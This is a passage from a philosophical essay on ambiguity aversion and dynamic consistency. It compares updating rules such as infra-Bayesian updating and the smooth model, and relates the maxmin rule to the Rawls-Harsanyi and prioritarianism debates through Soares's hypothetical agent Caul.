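Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think that the conflict discredits the Ellsberg preferences themselves. Following Gilboa and Schmeidler, they count a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after somebody explains the analysis to them. They argue that a person ought to be embarrassed by what the Ellsberg choices lead to once information arrives in stages, even if the choices look sensible on their own.

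Suppose the prize is $10, so bet 2a is worth $3.33 at worst and bet 2b is worth $6.67. A person can take 2a for free, or pay a small fee to choose between 2a and 2b after learning whether the ball is yellow. If she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, she pays the fee and plans to choose 2b. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to 2a, which now wins only if the ball is red. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. Either way she gets what 2a would have paid, minus a fee she didn't need to pay.

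If she does foresee her change of mind, she may instead prefer to avoid information. Suppose the choice between 2a and 2b is now free, and she can make it before or after learning whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses before, she gets 2b, worth $6.67. If she waits, she in effect gets 2a, worth $3.33, so she would pay up to $3.33 to avoid learning this before she chooses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who chooses not to look at all the available data.

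Siniscalchi accepts the test of rationality but says it must first be applied to the person's preferences. If she has reflected on them and decided to keep them, critics can't then object that they are inconsistent over time. He also denies that she dislikes information. By choosing before the news, she avoids information but also commits herself to 2b, so her choice might show only how much she values the commitment. Similarly, somebody who prefers an even chance of $10 to a sure $2 needn't enjoy risk.

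He separates the two with a modified example. Suppose a person betting on Ellsberg's urn can choose before the news, either red and yellow together or black alone, or wait and choose once she knows whether the ball is yellow. If she waits, she can plan to take the prize if the ball is yellow and bet on black otherwise. This plan is worth $6.67 at worst, whereas the best she can do without the news is $3.33. If she could commit herself to the plan, she would wait. Since she can't, she knows that she will switch from black to red, which leaves her with $3.33 again and exactly cancels the value of the information.

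Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They don't object to a smoker who flushes away his cigarettes, because he can't reason away his addiction. But they argue that a person can change how she thinks about uncertainty if she doesn't like the results. Siniscalchi replies that a person unhappy with the results would change how she thinks, and that there is no useful, objective line between the urge to smoke and a settled preference for red over black.

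Siniscalchi shows that such a person values information when she can commit to a plan, so "information aversion" is a misleading name for what is wrong. But she still has to pay for the commitment, which stops her from acting on a rule she endorses. Percy does the same when he pays up to 5¢ to keep the fair coin covered. Someone who cares more about ignoring branches that did not occur than about sticking to plans can accept that cost without contradiction.

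### Ways to restore consistency

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep both principles but require the agent's set of priors to be what they call rectangular. Priors in the set can be combined by taking the probabilities of each possible piece of news from one prior and the probabilities of what happens after each piece from any prior, with a different one allowed for each piece. The set is rectangular if it already contains every such combination.

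Percy's set leaves out the combination that gives the weighted coin a 40% chance of heads if the fair coin lands heads and a 60% chance if it lands tails. If he adds it, accepting whichever bet comes up is worth −6¢ at worst, because under this combination the weighting is always against the bet he gets. He then refuses before the toss as well as after it, and has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. But he has to take seriously the idea that how a fair coin lands is linked to the weighting of another coin, which is very close to Perry's view of the world.

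In Ellsberg's urn the restriction conflicts with the chooser's knowledge that a third of the balls are red. The prior for an urn with no black balls gives a 1/3 chance that the ball isn't yellow. The prior for an urn with no yellow balls gives red a 1/3 chance once she hears that the ball isn't yellow. Multiplying these chances gives a combined prior in which red has a probability of only 1/9. If she adds all such combinations to her set, bet 2a is still worth $3.33 at worst, but bet 2b is worth nothing. She now prefers 2a even before she hears that the ball isn't yellow, so she is consistent but no longer has the Ellsberg preferences.

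The difficulty depends on what she learns. If she were going to learn only whether the ball is red, her original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't be limited to the kinds of news for which it works.

The restriction is even tighter when several people have different information. Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, considers games in which each player knows their own type but not the others' types. If the players share a set of priors, dynamic consistency requires the set to be rectangular with respect to what each of them will learn. Ellis shows that if every combination of types is possible, all the priors in the set must assign the same probabilities to the players' types, though they can still differ about other facts.

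#### Letting beliefs depend on the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. Their agent chooses a plan and then updates its priors so that the plan still looks best. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with a sunk cost, money that a person has spent and can't recover.

Suppose a person can pay $3 before the draw to add a $10 prize on yellow. She then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on red or black, again for $10. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67 at worst. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $3.33, so she pays and plans to bet on black. If the fee were $4, she would not pay and would bet on red. Once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, the two bets offer the same prizes and she has the same information whether or not she has paid, yet her choice depends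 on a payment she can no longer recover.

Hanany and Klibanoff's rule makes this possible by discarding some of her priors. If she has paid, she drops every prior that gave black a probability below 1/6. After the news, the remaining priors give black and red each a chance of between 1/3 and 2/3. Each bet is now worth $3.33 before the fee, so she can follow her plan. If she hasn't paid, she keeps all her priors, and the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask how she could justify discarding priors in one case but not the other when she has heard the same news in both.

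Siniscalchi thinks the sunk cost is a distraction, because it only affects which plan is best. The purpose of the rule is to let beliefs depend on the plan, so he doesn't consider that dependence an objection. But he has a similar worry. Suppose that Ellsberg's urn contains thirty red balls and at most thirty-one black ones. If the ball drawn isn't yellow, the person bets on red or black for a prize of $1. If it is yellow, she receives either nothing or $1, and she knows in advance which.

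If yellow pays nothing, her best plan is to bet on red, and she keeps all her priors, which range from no black balls to thirty-one. If yellow pays $1, her best plan is to bet on black. To follow it, she has to drop every prior with fewer than thirty black balls, which leaves her almost certain of the odds. Changing what she would have received for a yellow ball has therefore removed nearly all her ambiguity about red and black. Ellsberg and most later writers understood ambiguity as a lack of information, but she has the same information in both cases.

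#### Keeping to some plans but not others

Bade's semi-consistent agents keep to their best unmixed plan when they receive a signal that may affect the payoffs, but the result of an independent coin toss doesn't change their preferences. If such an agent preferred a known 50% chance of 99¢ to a $1 bet on an ambiguous colour, it still does after a coin toss has selected the colour bet. The agent foresees this and considers only plans that it will follow. It makes no difference whether it sees the coin or the signal first.

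If we count the bookmaker's fair coin as a device of this kind, Percy's refusal after the toss is no longer a fault. He preferred getting nothing to taking bet 1 all along, and the coin gave him no reason to change his mind. This view has the advantage that ambiguity aversion can still affect behaviour. But although Bade's approach makes Percy's behaviour principled, he still gets nothing after looking, when he could have had 5¢.

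#### Asking what the agent expected to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that critics have applied dynamic consistency to the wrong plans. He imagines an investor in a company testing a drug. She knows that the chance of regular performance is 1/3, but not the chances of good or bad performance, and she has the Ellsberg preferences over her investments. The company then tells her only that performance isn't bad, and her preference changes.

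The standard argument that this is inconsistent depends on her having expected the company to report only whether performance was bad. But she might have thought that the company would either publish all the details or stay silent. If so, she also planned for silence, after which she would keep her original preference. That preference then agrees with what she would want in one of the cases she planned for, although it disagrees with what she wants after hearing that performance isn't bad. Hill argues that dynamic consistency, properly understood, requires only this agreement.

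Hill also proves that if an agent is consistent and expects exactly the reports that the theorist has in mind, her priors must satisfy what is essentially Epstein and Schneider's condition. A consistent agent with the Ellsberg preferences must therefore have had other possibilities in mind. Hill extends this to refusing information, arguing that an agent turns information down only if accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive, so the information she refuses is not really free.

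This is a good reply when a critic has merely assumed what somebody expected to learn. It helps Percy less, because the bookmaker can tell him exactly what he will see. If Percy knows that he will see the fair coin and nothing else, Hill's result means he must either adopt the larger set of priors and refuse before the toss, or keep his original set and be inconsistent.

#### What people do

Experiments provide some evidence about which principle people abandon. Ellis cites three studies of Ellsberg-style choices made in stages, published between 1997 and 2012, and reports that all three support updating rules that violate dynamic consistency. In the last, Dominiak and colleagues tested cases where the two principles predict different choices. More of their subjects satisfied consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

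This suggests that people are more like Percy than like Hanany and Klibanoff's agent. They respond to the bets that remain and abandon the old plan. It doesn't settle Siniscalchi's argument with Al-Najjar and Weinstein, which is about whether people would still be content with their choices after seeing where they lead.

### What Caul does after the coin lands

Caul can avoid Percy's problem if it has a whole-collection preference. Suppose a fair coin picks the bet separately in every world-part, and one version of Caul sees its coin land heads. It still doesn't know which world-part it is in. It has learned nothing about the collection except that at least one version has seen heads, which was almost certain beforehand if there are many versions. The plan to accept whichever bet comes up therefore still gives every version an expected 5¢, and backing out would still lower the minimum to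 −3¢, so Caul takes bet 1.

This works even with only two world-parts. Learning that at least one of the two coins landed heads raises each coin's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The plan is now worth (2/3) × −6¢ + (1/3) × 16¢ = 1.3¢ to the version at 40%, and 8.7¢ to the one at 60%. Backing out after heads would leave the version at 60% with −2¢, so Caul still prefers to follow the plan. If a single toss settled the bet for the whole collection, Caul would refuse both before and after seeing it, so there would be no conflict either.

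A self-locating Caul that applies the maxmin rule to its own location behaves differently. Once its coin has landed heads, it can no longer receive the gain it might have made after tails. For all it knows, it is the version at 40%, which expects to lose 6¢. It therefore backs out, as Percy does, and would have paid not to see the coin.

News about a version's location has the same effect. The whole-collection Caul keeps to a plan made for all the versions, while the self-locating Caul may want to change the plan at once.

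Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask people who stick to their plans why yellow should affect their decision once they know the ball isn't yellow. Caul can answer this too, because it believes that other versions of itself really did draw yellow balls, and it cares how they fare. Percy has no good answer, because for him the yellow ball is only something that might have happened.

This answer isn't quite complete. Soares gave Caul one version for each possible urn, which draws only one ball. To follow the plan, Caul has to keep judging each version by the odds it faced before the draw, not by the ball it drew. That fits Soares's description of Caul as guarding against bad odds rather than bad luck, but it is an extra commitment that doesn't follow from believing in the other versions.

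### Choosing a policy before learning anything

An agent that believes in only one world could get the same consistency by choosing a complete policy in advance. Under updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on the forum where Soares published his posts, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything. One reader who discussed the fair coin suggested combining this theory with the maxmin rule. An agent that used both would accept whichever bet came up, because doing so was the best policy before the toss.

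The reader who raised the original case objected that such an agent would no longer be distinctive. If it fixes its policy once and never updates, it always chooses a policy that some Bayesian could have chosen, so its aversion to ambiguity would show only if it were allowed to update.

The reply was an example in which the agent cares about one world that runs according to a program. The program takes one bit as input, representing the weighted coin, and the agent has a range of probabilities for that bit. The program may offer the agent only bet 1, offer only bet 2, or split the world into two copies and offer a different bet in each. The agent can calculate which of these the program does before it chooses a policy.

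If the program offers only one bet, the agent refuses, because the bet is worth −6¢ at worst. If the world splits, the agent accepts, because its two copies together gain 10¢ whichever way the coin fell. The agent therefore treats the bets much as Percy did, even though it never changes its policy.

Both readers have a point. Once the agent knows which program it faces, some Bayesian would make the same choice. But no single credence in heads fits all three choices, since none justifies refusing both bet 1 and bet 2. The example also depends on letting the agent do its calculation before it chooses a policy. If it instead had to choose while giving an even chance to each of the programs that offer only one bet, accepting would be worth 5¢ under every prior, as with the fair coin. An agent that was also updateless about which program it faces would therefore accept. How much ambiguity aversion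 remains depends on which facts the agent may learn before it fixes its policy.

#### Carrying the other branches forward

An agent can update and still be consistent by keeping track of what it would have received on the branches that did not occur. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a rule of this kind in 2020 as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents with sets of priors.

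Suppose the agent learns that the true state is in some set L, and that its plan would have given it g(s) in each state s outside L. Prior-by-prior updating values an action f by

min over p in C of [Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) / p(L)], summing over the states in L.

The infra-Bayesian rule doesn't divide each prior by its own p(L). It keeps the original probabilities of the states in L and attaches a constant to each prior, which is the expected value of the plan outside L under that prior. The agent then values f by

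min over p in C of [Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) over the states in L + Σ p(s) × u(g(s)) over the states outside L].

The full rule also shifts and rescales all these values together, which doesn't change their order. The expression in brackets is the value of the whole plan under p before the news, with f as the action the agent takes if L occurs. An action is therefore best after the news exactly when it completed the best plan before the news, given what the agent would have done outside L, so the agent is dynamically consistent.

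In Ellsberg's urn with a $10 prize, let x be the probability of black. Red has a probability of 1/3 and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − x. If yellow would have paid $10, the constant is $10 × (2/3 − x). A bet on black then has a value of

$10x + $10 × (2/3 − x) = $6.67

under every prior. A bet on red has a value of $3.33 + $10 × (2/3 − x), which falls to $3.33 when x is 2/3. These are the worst-case values after the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, before any rescaling:

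| Updating rule | What yellow would have paid | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | nothing or $10 | $3.33 | $0 |
| Infra-Bayesian | nothing | $3.33 | $0 |
| Infra-Bayesian | $10 | $3.33 | $6.67 |

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore chooses red in one case and black in the other, as the Ellsberg preferences require. Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, it does this without discarding any priors. But its choice still depends on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs applies to it too.

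The rule also gives the right result for the fair coin, provided the agent has the right plan. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have accepted bet 2 after tails, accepting bet 1 is worth 5¢ and refusing it is worth −3¢, so it accepts. If it would have refused bet 2 after tails, accepting bet 1 is worth −3¢ and refusing it is worth nothing, so it refuses. Updating this way preserves whatever plan the agent starts with, so an agent that plans to refuse both bets has no reason to change its plan when it sees the coin.

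## Is it reasonable to care only about the worst-off version?

A Caul with a whole-collection preference is consistent over time and stands by its choices, but its aims could still be foolish. Soares saw no good reason to care only about the worst-off version. In *Knightian uncertainty* he argued that the maxmin rule doesn't make an agent cautious, that ordinary utilities already contain the caution people want, and that the rule divides the agent's uncertainty arbitrarily.

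### Does the rule make an agent cautious?

The Game of Drawers is a problem for anyone who likes the maxmin rule because they want to avoid disaster. Caul could open drawer B and be sure of getting $2 or $10, but it opens drawer A, where it loses $1,000 99% of the time. Soares concluded that an agent following the rule guards against one kind of uncertainty and gambles on the rest as recklessly as any Bayesian.

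Caul's defender can answer that aversion to known risks belongs in the utility function, and that Caul can have a risk-averse one. Suppose each version starts with $10,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Opening drawer A is then as bad as losing about $772 for certain, whichever box the version faces, so Caul opens drawer B. Soares can hardly object, since he recommends that everyone else handle ruinous bets in the same way.

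If the payoffs are already in units of utility, the 99% chance of a loss is no longer an objection. Soares himself would open drawer A if he knew he faced box 1, because drawer A is worth 3 units there and drawer B is worth 2. He can still object that when Caul opens drawer A, the version at box 1 gains 1 unit and the version at box 2 loses 5, but that is an objection to how Caul weighs its versions against each other rather than to recklessness.

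Caul's defender might also appeal to the value of a guarantee, since the maxmin rule secures the highest expected payoff that the agent can count on under every prior. That value depends on the case. Percy is sure to keep his money when he refuses bet 1, but drawer A guarantees only an expected payoff of at least $3, from a gamble whose two results are about $100,000 apart. Someone would have to play it in box 1 about 11 million times before the expected total gain was as large as one standard deviation of the total.

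*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) lists three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls gave for when a guaranteed minimum is worth having. First, the chooser can't assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them. Second, the chooser cares very little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum. Third, the alternatives have outcomes that one can hardly accept. An example from Stephen Gardiner meets these conditions fairly well. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist, and you have no idea of the probabilities.

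Percy's coin meets only the first condition, because he values each cent of a 16¢ gain about as much as each cent of a 6¢ loss, and he could easily bear the loss. In the Game of Drawers, the outcome that is hard to accept is in drawer A, which Caul opens. Rawls's conditions concern the worst possible outcome, whereas Caul looks at the worst average. The conditions therefore give Caul little support in the cases Soares discussed.

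Even where the conditions hold, they may not favour the worst-case rule over expected utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) argued that the rule is reasonable only where expected utility theory recommends nearly the same choice. If someone's utility falls steeply below a minimum and barely rises above it, maximising expected utility will usually secure the minimum too. The two rules diverge when disaster is very improbable or the safe option requires giving up a great deal. Sunstein, writing on the regulation of technologies such as artificial intelligence, warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, sacrifice large benefits or create new risks of unknown probability.

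Soares recommended the maxmin rule to people who find it a useful heuristic. People tend to be overconfident, and most goods are worth less to them the more they have, so checking the worst case can correct for both overconfidence and overlooking these diminishing returns. He objected only that an agent without these faults would not need the rule.

### Is the caution already in the utilities?

Soares used his example of a thousand-sided die to show that a Bayesian can be cautious. He declines the risky package when the payoffs are in dollars but accepts it when they are in units of utility. He concluded that because utilities already include a person's fears and regrets, that person should move utility from unfortunate branches to fortunate ones whenever this raises the total.

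The original die is fair, so all thousand results fall under ordinary uncertainty, and each version of Caul averages over them. When the payoffs are in units of utility, Caul therefore takes the risky package, as Soares does. They disagree only about the quantum die in Soares's closing dialogue, where each result has its own version of Caul.

If "utility" covers everything an agent cares about, Caul's concern for the minimum is already part of its utility, and the argument from the die can't show that Caul has made a mistake.

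Utility might instead measure only how things go for each version, including its feelings about the others. Soares used this reading when he deducted the remorse of the 999 lucky versions from what each of them receives. But someone can object to an unequal result even if nobody feels remorse, as the parent who leaves equal sums to seven children may do. Whether a gain of 16 units for one version outweighs a loss of 6 for another is then a question about values. Soares's answer, that gains and losses trade one for one, needs a defence as much as Caul's does.

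### Where does ambiguity end?

Soares's third objection is that there is no need to separate the uncertainty Caul averages over from the uncertainty it guards against. If Caul treats its credence about a finished tennis match as either 0 or 1, it refuses to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one. When Soares's own credences are imprecise, he widens his error bars, expects to change his mind and still treats the uncertainty as ordinary. He thought that treating it differently means acting as if the uncertainty were in the world instead of in his head.

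One reply is that evidence can determine the set of priors. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) presents an economic model in which an agent has several probability assignments and a degree of belief in each. The paper gives two examples of where such a set might come from. In one, a manager asks several experts for the probability that a venture will succeed, and they give different numbers. In the other, a forecaster has a model whose parameters past data have only narrowed down, perhaps to a 95% confidence interval, and each value implies a different forecast.

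Denti and Pomatto (2022) study a special case of this model in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true probability law. We can use this as a test for what counts as ambiguity. Many tosses would reveal how Percy's coin is weighted, and many draws (with the balls put back) would reveal what is in Ellsberg's urn. A hundred matches between Anabel and Zara would show which is stronger. But "my credence should be either 0 or 1" only restates that one of them won, and doesn't describe two laws that might govern their matches.

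On this test, Caul should still consider two world-parts after the match is over, one in which its player had a 1% chance of winning and one in which she had a 99% chance. At odds of a billion to one, a $1 bet has an expected value of about $10 million for the version with the 1% chance, so Caul accepts it. The friend's logical sentence makes no difference until Caul works out whether it is true.

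This removes Soares's most embarrassing example but not every arbitrary choice. What data could reveal depends on which repetitions the agent has in mind. An interval also needs a cut-off. With a 95% interval, a prior just inside the boundary can determine what a maxmin agent does, while a prior just outside has no effect. Gardiner wants people to consider only "realistic" threats, which rules out the fear that the laws of physics are a trick, but someone still has to decide which threats are realistic.

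A well-drawn line also doesn't explain why an agent should be more cautious on one side of it. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who guesses that a certain expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. She thinks this guess is much less informed than knowing that a lottery ticket has a 20% chance of winning, so she wants to be more careful when she relies on it. Her caution is understandable, but Soares could say that she should just expect to revise her guess more often.

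Caul has a better reason for treating the two sides differently, because it thinks other versions of itself exist on one side and the other involves only luck. But that belief is weak, since not knowing how a coin is weighted is no evidence that a separate world exists for each possible weighting.

### Between the average and the minimum

So far we have compared an agent that averages over its versions with one that looks only at the minimum. The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues includes many agents in between. For a finite number of world-parts, it values an action a at

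V(a) = Σ m(i) × φ(E_i(a)), summing over all the world-parts i.

This is second-order expected utility again, with φ as the curve. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. If φ bends so that each extra unit of expected utility adds less, low expectations count for more than high ones.

The smooth model separates an agent's beliefs, which the weights describe, from its attitude to ambiguity, which φ describes. The maxmin rule combines the two, so if one maxmin agent has a larger set of priors than another, we can't tell from the set alone whether it has less information or dislikes ambiguity more. With the smooth model, we can hold Caul's beliefs fixed and ask how much extra concern for badly placed versions would be reasonable.

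A convenient family of curves, which includes the two used earlier for Caul's near relative, is

φ(x) = −e^(−kx), with k greater than zero.

On any of these curves, adding the same amount to every expected utility never changes the agent's choice. To find the sure payoff c that an action is worth, we solve φ(c) = V(a), which gives

c = −(1/k) × ln[Σ m(i) × e^(−k × E_i(a))].

Take bet 1 with payoffs in cents and equal weights on the 40% and 60% world-parts, where it is worth −6¢ and +16¢. The agent refuses it when c is negative, which means when

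½e^(6k) + ½e^(−16k) > 1.

This holds once k is above about 0.097. The table shows how the value changes with k:

| k | What bet 1 is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to +5¢ | accepts |
| 0.01 | +4.4¢ | accepts |
| 0.05 | +2.1¢ | accepts |
| 0.1 | −0.1¢ | refuses |
| 0.5 | −4.6¢ | refuses |
| 1 | −5.3¢ | refuses |
| without limit | approaches −6¢ | refuses |

We can see why the value approaches the minimum by rewriting it as

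c = −6 − (1/k) × ln[½ + ½e^(−22k)].

When k is large, the second term in the square brackets almost disappears, leaving c close to −6 + 0.69/k. So the average and the minimum are opposite ends of one scale. Klibanoff and colleagues likewise describe the maxmin rule as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

An agent with a finite k avoids some of Caul's stranger behaviour. If the 40% world-part has a weight of only 0.001, an agent with k = 1 values bet 1 at +0.9¢ and accepts it, while Caul still refuses. The size of the stakes can also change the agent's choice, whereas Caul refuses at any stakes. With equal weights and k = 0.1, the agent narrowly refuses bet 1 at the original stakes, but at a tenth of the stakes it values the bet at +0.4¢ and accepts.

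The value of k also determines how much an extra cent for one version counts relative to an extra cent for another. An extra cent for a version that expects −6¢ counts e^(22k) times as much as one for a version that expects +16¢. This ratio is about 8 at the value of k where the agent starts to refuse bet 1, and more than 3 billion when k is 1. No such ratio exists for Caul, because an extra cent for the better-off version counts for nothing.

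The exponential curve becomes extreme sooner than this suggests. It levels off at high payoffs, which limits how much a gain can add. With equal weights and k above about 0.116, no gain for the version at 60%, however large, makes up for a 6¢ loss for the version at 40%. Someone who thinks a large enough gain should outweigh that loss needs a smaller k or a curve that doesn't level off.

The smooth model doesn't entirely answer Soares's point about caution either. If money counts at face value and the two boxes have equal weights, the agent prefers drawer A once k is above about 0.345 per dollar, or 0.00345 for each cent. It refuses bet 1 only if k is about 28 times as large. So on these curves, an agent that turns down Percy's bet also takes the gamble that loses $1,000 99% of the time. Avoiding that gamble requires a suitable utility function for money, as it did for Caul.

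The quantum die is at the other end of the range. The risky package is better by only 0.001 units on average, so a k of about 0.000002 per unit is enough for an agent to reject it. Someone can agree with Caul about that die while caring only very slightly more about unlucky versions than Soares does.

### The worst-off person

Rawls and Harsanyi argued about a similar choice between people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that a society's institutions are just if its members would have agreed on them without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. He thought that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would judge each arrangement by how it treats the worst-off, which led to his difference principle. Harsanyi had used the same device in the 1950s, but he gave the chooser an equal chance of being each member of society. A chooser who maximises expected utility would then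 prefer the society with the highest average utility.

The essay *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* connects Harsanyi's position with Laplace's rule for choosing in ignorance, which treats unknown possibilities as equally likely, and Rawls's with Wald's rule, which judges each option by its worst case. If we apply these rules to Caul's two versions, Harsanyi's chooser values bet 1 at 5¢ and Rawls's values it at −6¢.

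In Harsanyi's best-known objection, someone living in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is therefore death, which is worse than having a poor job, so the maximin principle requires taking the New York job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi wrote that, by the same reasoning, you could never cross a street.

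This doesn't apply to Caul when the odds are known. If Caul knows that one flight in ten million crashes, each of its versions averages over that risk and may well fly. If it knows only that the chance is between one in ten million and one in a million, it uses the higher figure and probably still flies. Only a Caul that treats all uncertainty as ambiguity has to stay in New York.

Harsanyi also argued that people who follow the principle behind the veil act as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off person, and that nothing could justify so high a probability. This would be a good objection to a self-locating agent that expected to turn out to be the unlucky version. But in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974), Rawls said that the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and the maximin criterion of fairness are "two very different things", and he gave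 reasons for the criterion that don't depend on the rule.

The same distinction applies to Caul. If Caul has a preference about the whole collection of versions, it doesn't expect to be the worst-off one, so it needs something like Rawls's criterion of fairness rather than his rule for choosing in ignorance.

Harsanyi also gave examples against the criterion. In one, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thought it should go to the otherwise healthy patient, because it would do much more good. He also objected that the principle would require funding a very expensive treatment that slightly helped the worst-off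 person, even if many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

Caul makes the same kind of choice. It turns down 16¢ for one version to save another version 6¢, and would turn down a million dollars as readily. Its position is easier to defend in one respect. Harsanyi argued that if the original agreement were a historical event, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their ancestors had sacrificed their interests. Versions of Caul with a whole-collection preference wouldn't complain, because each would have made the same choice. But their agreement isn't evidence that the preference is a good one, since versions of Soares would agree just as fully to maximise the average.

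Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about what utilities measure. Economists usually infer them from gambles, and Rawls objected that someone's taste for gambling has no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that willingness to gamble shows how much people want things. If someone pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of $1,000, then $1,000 must be worth at least a thousand times as much to them as $5. Even if he was right, and a version's utility measures how important its payoffs are to it, we still need a view about how to combine the versions' utilities, which φ adds in the smooth model.

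Richard Arneson reaches a similar position about Rawls in *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*. He finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but thinks the simple sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

### Priority between versions

Prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, lies between maximizing the sum and maximizing the minimum. It gives extra weight to benefits for badly off people, but not absolute priority. The smooth model has the same form if we treat the versions as people and apply φ to their prospects.

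A common reason for giving special weight to the worst-off people's interests is that people lead separate lives. If you lose something and a stranger gains more, the stranger's gain doesn't compensate you. This reason may also apply to versions of one agent, depending on whether they are more like different people or different ways one person's life might go.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, used this difference to argue against prioritarianism. *In Defence of the Priority View*, by their critic Porter (2012), describes their cases. In the first, one person has a 50% chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the day, and a 50% chance of developing a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. She must choose a treatment before she knows which impairment she will develop.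 One treatment would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, and the other would cure the slight one. Both offer her the same expected utility, so she is indifferent between them.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger helping her could reasonably be indifferent too, but a prioritarian would have to favour the treatment for the very severe impairment. Suppose either treatment adds 10 units of utility if she needs it, raising her from 20 to 30 or from 80 to 90. If moral value is the square root of utility (chosen only for illustration), the first improvement adds 1.01 units of moral value and the second adds 0.54.

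Now suppose a group of people is at risk, half of whom will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the stranger should provide the treatment for the very severe impairment, and the surveys they cite suggest that many people share this view. They attribute the change to the number of people involved. When only one person is at risk, she faces a possible loss in return for a possible gain of her own, whereas in a group one person bears the loss and someone else, who is better off, gets the gain.

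Bet 1 fits either description, depending on what exists. If there is just one world, and the 40% and 60% weightings are only possibilities, then one agent faces both the −6¢ and the +16¢ prospects. On Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view, it is reasonable to weigh these without giving the loss extra weight. If both world-parts exist, one version of the agent has the bad prospect and another has the good one. The version at 40% never benefits from what happens at 60%, so there is some reason to give its loss extra weight.

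This would also justify the line that Soares thought arbitrary. Caul averages over heads and tails within a world-part because they are two ways that things may go for the same version, but doesn't average across world-parts, where some versions gain and others lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve draw the line in the same place, between one person's risks and conflicts among several people. Percy can't use this defence, because he believes in only one version of himself.

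The defence assumes that the versions are separate in the way that matters. Greaves would deny this for branches, since she thinks that everyone who receives something there is me. But Steuwer argues in *One by one* that the separateness of persons would still matter even if it didn't matter whether we persist as the same person. If so, calling all the versions "Caul" may not settle the question. The relevant fact seems to be that nobody experiences both the loss at 40% and the gain at 60%.

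Even between people, the separateness of persons may not favour the worse-off. Porter cites David Brink's point that if only a gain to the same person could make up for a loss, we could never help a badly off person at someone else's expense, however great their need. When Caul refuses bet 1, the version at 60% gives up 16¢ and gets nothing in return. Harsanyi made a similar point about Rawls's appeal to Kant. If putting one person's great need above another's trivial one treats the second as a mere means, then doing the reverse treats the first that way even more. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) goes further and argues that the case against prioritarianism rests on intuitions about the worse-off that are unrelated to separateness.

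Porter rejects the contrast between the two cases because he doesn't find it counterintuitive to prefer the treatment for the very severe impairment when only one person is at risk. He reasons that her need would be greater if she developed that impairment. He adds that Otsuka and Voorhoeve offer no survey evidence that most people share their view of the case. A prioritarian can therefore use the same weights for one person as for many. *The Priority View* (2018) explains why the number of people needn't matter. On this account, helping the worse-off is important because they are worse off than they could have been, not because they are worse off than others.

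If Porter is right, extra concern for a badly placed version doesn't depend on whether the other versions exist. But his view doesn't support Caul's way of choosing. Porter gives extra weight to the worse result even though the person with the impairments faces known odds of 50%, so an agent that followed him would also give extra weight to bad luck within each world-part. In the Game of Drawers, it would worry about losing $1,000 as well as about facing box 1, and would choose drawer B if it gave the loss enough extra weight.

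Comparisons with versions that don't exist might also matter. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, discusses a case from Otsuka with two possible people, only one of whom will exist. One outcome seems better than the other, and prioritarianism can explain why. Egalitarianism seems unable to, because it is concerned with how people compare, but O'Brien argues that it matters when someone is worse off than a person who could have existed. If O'Brien is right, even an agent in a single world might have some reason to care that it is worse off than another possible version would have been.

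None of these arguments supports giving the worst-off version absolute priority. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's comparison of one person with several supports giving a loss more weight when somebody else gets the gain, but it doesn't support ignoring the gain. Porter distinguishes prioritarianism from views that always favour the worst-off. A prioritarian might refuse bet 1 at 16¢ and accept it at $16, whereas Caul would refuse it whatever the amount.
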